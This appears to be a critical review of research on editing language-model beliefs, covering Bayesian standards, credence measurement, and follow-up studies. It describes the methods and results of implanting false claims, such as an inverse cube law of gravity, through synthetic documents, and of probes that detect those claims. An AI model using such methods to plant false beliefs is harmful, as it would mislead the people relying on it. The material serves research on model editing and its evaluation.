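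The equations used to test "and" and "or" hold only if A and B are independent, although Hase and colleagues describe them as basic axioms of probability. In the toy example before the edit, the probability that the woman went to the third school and is a politician is 1/13 × 0.7, or about 0.054. Multiplying the two separate probabilities gives about 0.011, so a coherent agent would fail the test. This flaw probably made little difference to their results, because B was a randomly chosen sentence and would seldom have been related to A. A safer test would be whether P(A and B) + P(A or B) equals P(A) + P(B), which holds for any two claims.

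### Whether a different Bayesian would agree

The downstream result depends on the choice of Bayesian model. In the formula for occupation, the person appears only in the term P(school | person). The corpus may contain ten sentences about a person's occupation, but they count only as a small part of the pooled totals for the schools she may have attended. The paper's appendix confirms that, given the school, occupation does not depend on the person.

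People don't usually reason this way. If we had read several times that someone was a film producer and then learned that she had gone to a different university, we would still think she was a film producer.

A Bayesian model could treat people like this too. Suppose that each person has one lasting occupation, that this woman is either a producer or a politician, and that any sentence about her occupation is right 60% of the time. Eight sentences call her a producer and two call her a politician. After the edit we are sure of her school, where 20% of graduates become producers and 70% politicians. The odds that she is a producer are then

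(0.2 / 0.7) × (0.6 / 0.4)^(8 − 2) ≈ 3.3

which is a probability of about 76%. This Bayesian keeps the old answer. If the sentences had been split six to four, the odds would have been about 0.64, and it would have switched to politician. A language model that goes on calling her a producer could be failing to update or could be giving her own record its proper weight, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two.

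The chosen model can be defended because it fits the way Hase and colleagues made the corpus. Where a person's school is known, each sentence about their occupation is a fresh draw from that school's distribution, so the person has no lasting occupation for the Bayesian to learn. But the language model had to infer this from the sentences alone. At least six out of every ten sentences about a person's occupation agree, which would also happen if each person had one occupation and some of the sentences were mistaken.

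I would not conclude that the language model was reasoning well, though.

An edit that affected only one prompt would produce the same scores. Testing the model on people whose occupation the corpus never mentions could show whether an edit had wider effects. Both kinds of Bayesian would then have to predict the occupation from the school, so a language model that ignored the new school would be wrong by either standard.

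The prior also matters. Adding one to each count has a modest effect with three schools. With 1,000 possible schools, the same ten sentences would give the first school a probability of 7/1,010, or less than 1%, even though six of them name it.

Hase and colleagues concede that a language model could be asked to imitate many different Bayesian models. Theirs was given the dependencies between relations, which another might have to learn. Another might also share evidence between similar schools, because people from Harvard and Yale probably have similar occupations. Exact updating doesn't help much if the model behind it is wrong. In *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, updates that broke Bayes' rule often led to better task results than exact ones, which suggests that the language models' probabilistic assumptions were mistaken.

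The experiment also covers only one small language model and one editing method. Hase and colleagues say that a larger model might do better, and that the testbed is meant for finding this out.

### Using the model's own priors as the standard

An earlier study, *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023), compared what a model believed after learning a fact with what the same model had previously believed conditional on that fact, so it did not have to choose a separate Bayesian reasoner as the standard.

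Their artificial language could only describe the order of 200 objects, with sentences such as "aRb" for "a comes before b". Fifteen simulated authors wrote the training texts. Each author was consistent, but they did not always agree with one another. Betz and Richardson measured a model's credence in "aRb" by hiding the middle letter and taking the probability the model gave to R. For a conditional credence, they put the evidence in front of the sentence.

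The 60 models Betz and Richardson trained were not coherent at first. Some broke more than 15% of the constraints of the form "if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c". Betz and Richardson then had each model write texts starting from its strongest beliefs and train on them, which made its credences more coherent. Finally, they introduced a fact that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. When they mixed the fact into this self-training, the models came to believe it and moved their other credences roughly in the direction Bayes' rule requires, though with substantial errors. When the models trained on the new fact alone, they accepted it, but their other credences became badly incoherent.

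Training on the new fact alone is the closest of these procedures to an ordinary edit. It failed differently from the edits in the later experiment, which barely changed other answers, perhaps because a rank-one change over 40 steps is too small to disturb much. Training on a fact by itself did not lead the model to draw the right consequences in either study. The self-training result suggests that a model may need to work out the consequences and train on those too, at least in a language this simple.

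A standard based on the model's own priors takes its background beliefs into account, but a model with absurd priors can meet it. Hase and colleagues prefer an outside reasoner because it shows more directly how a rational agent would respond to the evidence. Comparing the model with an outside reasoner can also reveal absurd priors, but it requires the modelling choices described above.

### Two ways to express a credence

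Both studies measure a model's credences by the probabilities of its next words, and it is disputed whether this is the right measure. Hase and colleagues raise the difficulty themselves, as the last of their twelve problems. Suppose a model is 80% confident that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter*. It could give a probability of 80% to the answer "Cowboy Carter", or a probability of 100% to the answer "Cowboy Carter, I am 80% sure of it".

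Now suppose a developer wants to raise this confidence to 95%. Raising the probability of "Cowboy Carter" to 95% may not change how sure the model says it is. If the developer instead makes the model always give a longer answer that states its confidence, the probability that it says "Cowboy Carter" rises to 100%, so anyone reading the probabilities would think it too confident. Developers can't just choose between probabilities and words, because nobody knows which one a given model uses to express confidence. Training on human ratings seems to push models towards expressing doubt in words, or towards not expressing it at all.

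A model's stated confidence can be much higher than the confidence implied by its token probabilities. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the gap averaged 25 to 60 percentage points for small chat models on a hard multiple-choice test.

Token probabilities also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and measured the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a confidence. The ranking of the answers also changed, so rescaling the probabilities would not fix the problem. An instruction to edit a model's credence to 95% is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a prompt.

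Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, discuss a third method, asking the same question many times and counting the answers. They think language models plausibly have credences, but warn that all three methods might fail to track them. If so, most published claims about what models believe, and how strongly, would be false.

The artificial language has no phrase for "I am 80% sure", which removes one of the two channels. But its true/false sentences provide a second way to measure credence, which is the probability of "true" after the full sentence. This is the closest measure here to the yes-or-no one that Hofweber and colleagues proposed, and it differs from the probability of the new object. Editing pushes the object's probability close to 1, so an average gap of 0.52 means that the probability of "true" averaged only about a half. By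 this second measure, many of the edits that scored 1.00 did not clearly install even the intended fact.

By the same account, this model may not have had beliefs. It had no further training to reward truthfulness. Its corpus also contained false sentences by design, so the model doesn't fit the possible exception that Hofweber and colleagues allow for models trained on text chosen for its truth. Its scores still measure how far an edit's effects fall short of the chosen target, but they may not be evidence of how a model with beliefs would revise them.

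## How researchers have responded

The edits in the testbed changed one answer but not the answers that should follow from it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) looked for a method that does better in larger models. They list the critique among the philosophical work that inspired them, and thank Peter Hase for discussion and feedback.

### Measuring how deeply a model believes an edit

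Slocum and colleagues study "belief depth", or how much an edited claim behaves like something the model learned in ordinary training. They check whether the model uses the claim in tasks that depend on it only indirectly, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements.

Their main experiments installed 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims were of four kinds:

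| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

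The researchers compared three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive instructions asserting the claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they broke each claim into many one-sentence edits and used AlphaEdit, a recent method that changes the weights thought to store a fact. The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on generated articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the claim as true. They used 40,000 documents for each claim, at a cost of about $80, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

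One of the false claims was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the models applied it, the researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They used a second model to classify each answer as fitting the false claim or the true one. Models edited by prompting or by documents usually applied the false claim, though less reliably when the claim was egregiously false. AlphaEdit often installed only one aspect of a claim.

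Prompting did much worse than document training when the models were challenged. The researchers told the models that they had been finetuned on something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the implanted claim, and had Claude argue against them for four turns. The prompted models often gave the claim up. The document-trained models mostly kept it, except for some egregious claims, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B changed sides partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

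This kind of robustness is not clearly a sign of good belief revision. Every claim was false, so the opponent in the debate was right. A rational agent should lose some confidence when someone points out real contradictions in its beliefs. Developers may still prefer a robust model if they want their own corrections to survive a user's arguments.

For the internal test, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones. After prompting or document training, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. A stricter test put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and trained probes to find any difference between them. They caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and missed three of the five about earlier events.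 Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claim. Their documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have detected that.

### Writing the consequences into the edit

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues started with a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and implications. All the documents for that claim had to fit the description. They say that this helps with underspecified edits. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, either the length of the year changes or something keeps it the same, and the description can specify which. A universe context for "Obama and Trudeau are compatriots" could likewise specify that both men are Canadian.

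This approach deals with missing context by having developers stipulate the conclusions to draw from the new fact, so they don't have to work out what a rational agent would conclude. That is practical for the consequences they think of, but a few paragraphs can't cover all of them, and the model has to work out the rest. The tests also record only which side an answer favours, so they can't show whether the model's credence in a probable consequence moved by the right amount.

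The method also does not get a model to weigh its sources. In an appendix, Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody in particular. The attribution made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

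The researchers then put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others, although models easily recognised that such documents were false when asked about them. The only training that prevented belief in all the claims used chats in which the model was instructed to pretend that the claim was true.

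An agent that treated the documents as evidence should not believe them when all 40,000 carry a notice that they are false. The result therefore fits the view of Hofweber and colleagues that an edit is something done to a model from outside, even when the edit is made by training on documents. It also contrasts with Krasheninnikov's experiments, where earlier training had given the model a reason to favour one tag, whereas nothing in the document training rewarded attention to the notice.

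The variety of the documents mattered much more than their apparent authority. Models trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the universe context, instead of varied documents, did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions about indirect consequences. This may partly explain the testbed's results, since each of its edits trained the model on a single short statement. The size of the weight change is a less likely explanation, because Slocum and colleagues found that rank-one corrections like the testbed's can install claims firmly if training makes ten passes through the documents instead of one.

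Edits that taught egregiously false claims stayed brittle even when the training documents were varied. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Edits generally worked better when the unedited model assigned the claim a higher probability. A likely reason for the brittleness is that so much else in the model's training assumes the ordinary law of gravity. The universe context revises only a few of those assumptions, and a model that looks for contradictions will find them in the rest. Some of this brittleness may be reasonable, because an agent should need far more evidence to give up a law of physics than to revise a belief about a golfer.

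*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method but doesn't cite the critique. The method presents each new fact in a short story that explains how it came about. The model then generates related facts from its existing knowledge and combines them with the new one to make questions. For example, if the new fact is that Robert Sterling has become chief executive of McDonald's, one question might be "What is the slogan of the company Robert Sterling leads?" One copy of the model answers with the story in its context, and a second copy learns to give the same answers without the story.

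They tested Qwen3-32B on realistic updates, such as new officials and company heads. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model recalled 96.5% of the new facts but correctly answered only 4.3% of the questions that needed one of those facts as an intermediate step. The story method scored 93.8% on these multi-step questions. A version trained only on direct questions about each fact scored 88.7%, so training on multi-step questions accounts for a modest part of the gain on this test. It mattered more when a question required two or three new facts. With step-by-step reasoning, the full story method answered 99% of those questions correctly, and the version trained on direct questions answered 84%.

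Implausible edits caused the same trouble that Slocum and colleagues found. On a benchmark with claims such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish", the score on multi-step questions fell from 89.0% to 43.6% when the model reasoned before answering. In one case it recalled an edited fact about a marriage, called it fictional and returned to its earlier belief. Training on the first copy's reasoning as well as its answers raised the score to 83.0%. The benchmark counts such reversals as errors, but a model that rejects an absurd claim may be revising its beliefs well.

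Gao and colleagues also replaced the stories with bare facts, and scores fell substantially. The reasoning produced by the copy that could see the new fact often included statements that the fact conflicted with its existing knowledge and that it would go along with the fact because the user wanted it to. The second copy then learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption. This result supports Hase and colleagues' complaint about missing context.

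### Keeping facts outside the weights

Another response is to stop editing weights, as Pinter and Elhadad proposed in 2023, before the critique appeared. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, not to be accurate, so they argue that correcting facts one at a time can't make it a reliable source and that offering such corrections encourages people to trust it as one. They prefer systems that keep facts in a separate store and retrieve them when needed, leaving the language model to handle language and inference.

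Hase and colleagues reply that developers will still need control over a model's individual beliefs. Retrieval can give the model a new fact, but it doesn't remove sensitive information from the weights, and the model may not follow the retrieved text when it conflicts with what the model already learned.

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, supported the case for retrieval with experiments. They applied ten editing methods to Llama 2, making hundreds of edits one after another before testing the model. Four of the methods that change weights, including the widely used ROME and MEMIT, kept almost none of the new facts. GRACE, which stores its edits separately, kept over 90% but did poorly when the question was reworded. The best score on reworded questions was 24%. Only one method showed any ability to use the new facts in further reasoning, and it scored about 10%.

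Their alternative, selective contextual reasoning, does not change the model's weights. The system finds the stored text most relevant to a question and asks the model whether it is actually relevant. If so, the system adds the text to the prompt. Otherwise, the model answers without it. They report balanced performance across all their tests without training. Their survey of earlier critiques covers Pinter and Elhadad but not Hase and colleagues.

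These results are a good reason to prefer retrieval for facts that change often, but they do less to answer the critique. Retrieval avoids damaging the model's weights. However, when the prompt includes "The Space Needle is in London", it is still just as unclear how the model should answer related questions, such as whether Seattle ever had a tower.

*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) cites the critique in one sentence, as a reason for an external store that people can audit. The store records each claim with its source and a degree of confidence. Under a fixed rule, the system accepts a user's correction if its confidence in the disputed claim is below 0.75. If its confidence is higher, it accepts the correction only when a separate collection of documents supports it. The system logs every decision and admits to an error only if the log contains a matching change.

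Cochinescu tested the design on a half-billion-parameter model, using 60 facts about capital cities. When users disputed a claim already in the store, the system accepted 12 of 27 true corrections and 19 of 131 false ones. But it accepted every correction about a claim it had not yet stored, which raised the overall acceptance rate for false corrections to 42%. Several of the checks Cochinescu had set in advance failed, and he did not compare the design with weight editing. The explicit rule is useful because developers can read it, disagree with it and change it, whereas a finetuned model's policy on whose claims to accept is hard to discover. But the rule covers only the disputed claim and doesn't determine what else should change.

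### Shortcuts and missing targets

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) question whether the reported successes of model editing are real. They don't cite Hase and colleagues. Their argument starts from adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Popular editing methods also search for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. Liu and colleagues suspected that these methods find similar shortcuts, linking the subject's name directly to the new answer regardless of the words between them.

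Researchers tested nine editing methods on two models and four datasets, with 2,000 edits for each dataset. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. They then gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had understood the edit should not continue with "English".

On the CounterFact dataset, edited versions of Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to the ordinary prompt 96% to 98% of the time, and to the negated prompt 67% to 77% of the time. Similarly, in the reverse experiment, after an edit stating that a person's mother tongue is *not* English, models usually still gave "English" as the answer. When asked whether the edited statement was true or false, the Llama models output "true" in 46% to 77% of the cases counted, and the Qwen models in 27% to 37%.

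Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they write that every method collapsed on every dataset. On the WikiData counterfactual dataset, the Llama models wrongly gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts. Their tables also have no figures for the models before editing. An unedited model that knows Darrieux was French might well continue "is not" with "English", and the testbed's small model handled negation badly before anyone edited it. The true/false test is better evidence because it leaves out cases where the model already said "true" before the edit. Its results also agree with those of the testbed's own true/false test, on which editing made the model worse.

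The shortcut diagnosis identifies a flaw in editing methods, whereas Hase and colleagues mainly argue that the goal of editing is not well defined. If a model is edited to believe that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, everyone can agree that it should not then deny this, and better training data might fix a method that fails this test. But even a method that passed would leave open whether the model should now think that she grew up in England, and no improvement in the method can settle that question. Both diagnoses can be right, and shortcuts may be one reason why edits fail to spread to related facts.

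### The standard tests continue

Meanwhile, editing researchers have kept most of their tests. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, call the original three reliability (the new answer), generalizability (rewordings) and locality (unrelated facts). A study by He and colleagues used all three and added portability, the ability to use a new fact in further reasoning. Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a new editing method for success on original and reworded questions, locality and portability. This small sample of papers suggests that the main change has been the wider use of portability, which tests consequences that the benchmark treats as certain. None of the papers uses the testbed or compares a model's credences with those of a Bayesian reasoner.

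Portability questions can run into the same problem, that the correct result of an edit is undefined. One edit used by He and colleagues makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. A portability question asks for the currency of his country of citizenship, and the expected answer is "Syrian pound", as if Syria were his only country. A locality question asks for his country of citizenship "which is not Syria", and the expected answer is "America", which implies that he has two. Each answer is reasonable, but the edit request did not specify whether the new citizenship replaced the old one.

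Even on the same questions, scores depend on how researchers mark the answers. Pohl and colleagues compared four editing methods on GPT-J. On CounterFact, MEMIT came first when the new answer only had to be more probable than the old one. It came third when the model had to write the answer, and last when each word of the answer had to be the model's top prediction. On RippleEdits, a benchmark for the wider effects of edits, the unedited model scored 54.3% on written answers, higher than any edited model. Some RippleEdits questions test whether a model retains facts from before the edit, which may have helped the unedited model.

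Some later citations of the critique are loose. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) presents a benchmark for how well chatbots track a user's changing opinions. It summarises Hase and colleagues as arguing that current editing methods lack the consistency and locality needed for trustworthy management of beliefs. The part about consistency is fair, but the testbed's edits did well on locality. The summary also leaves out the main argument, that for many edits nobody has said what a consistent result would be.
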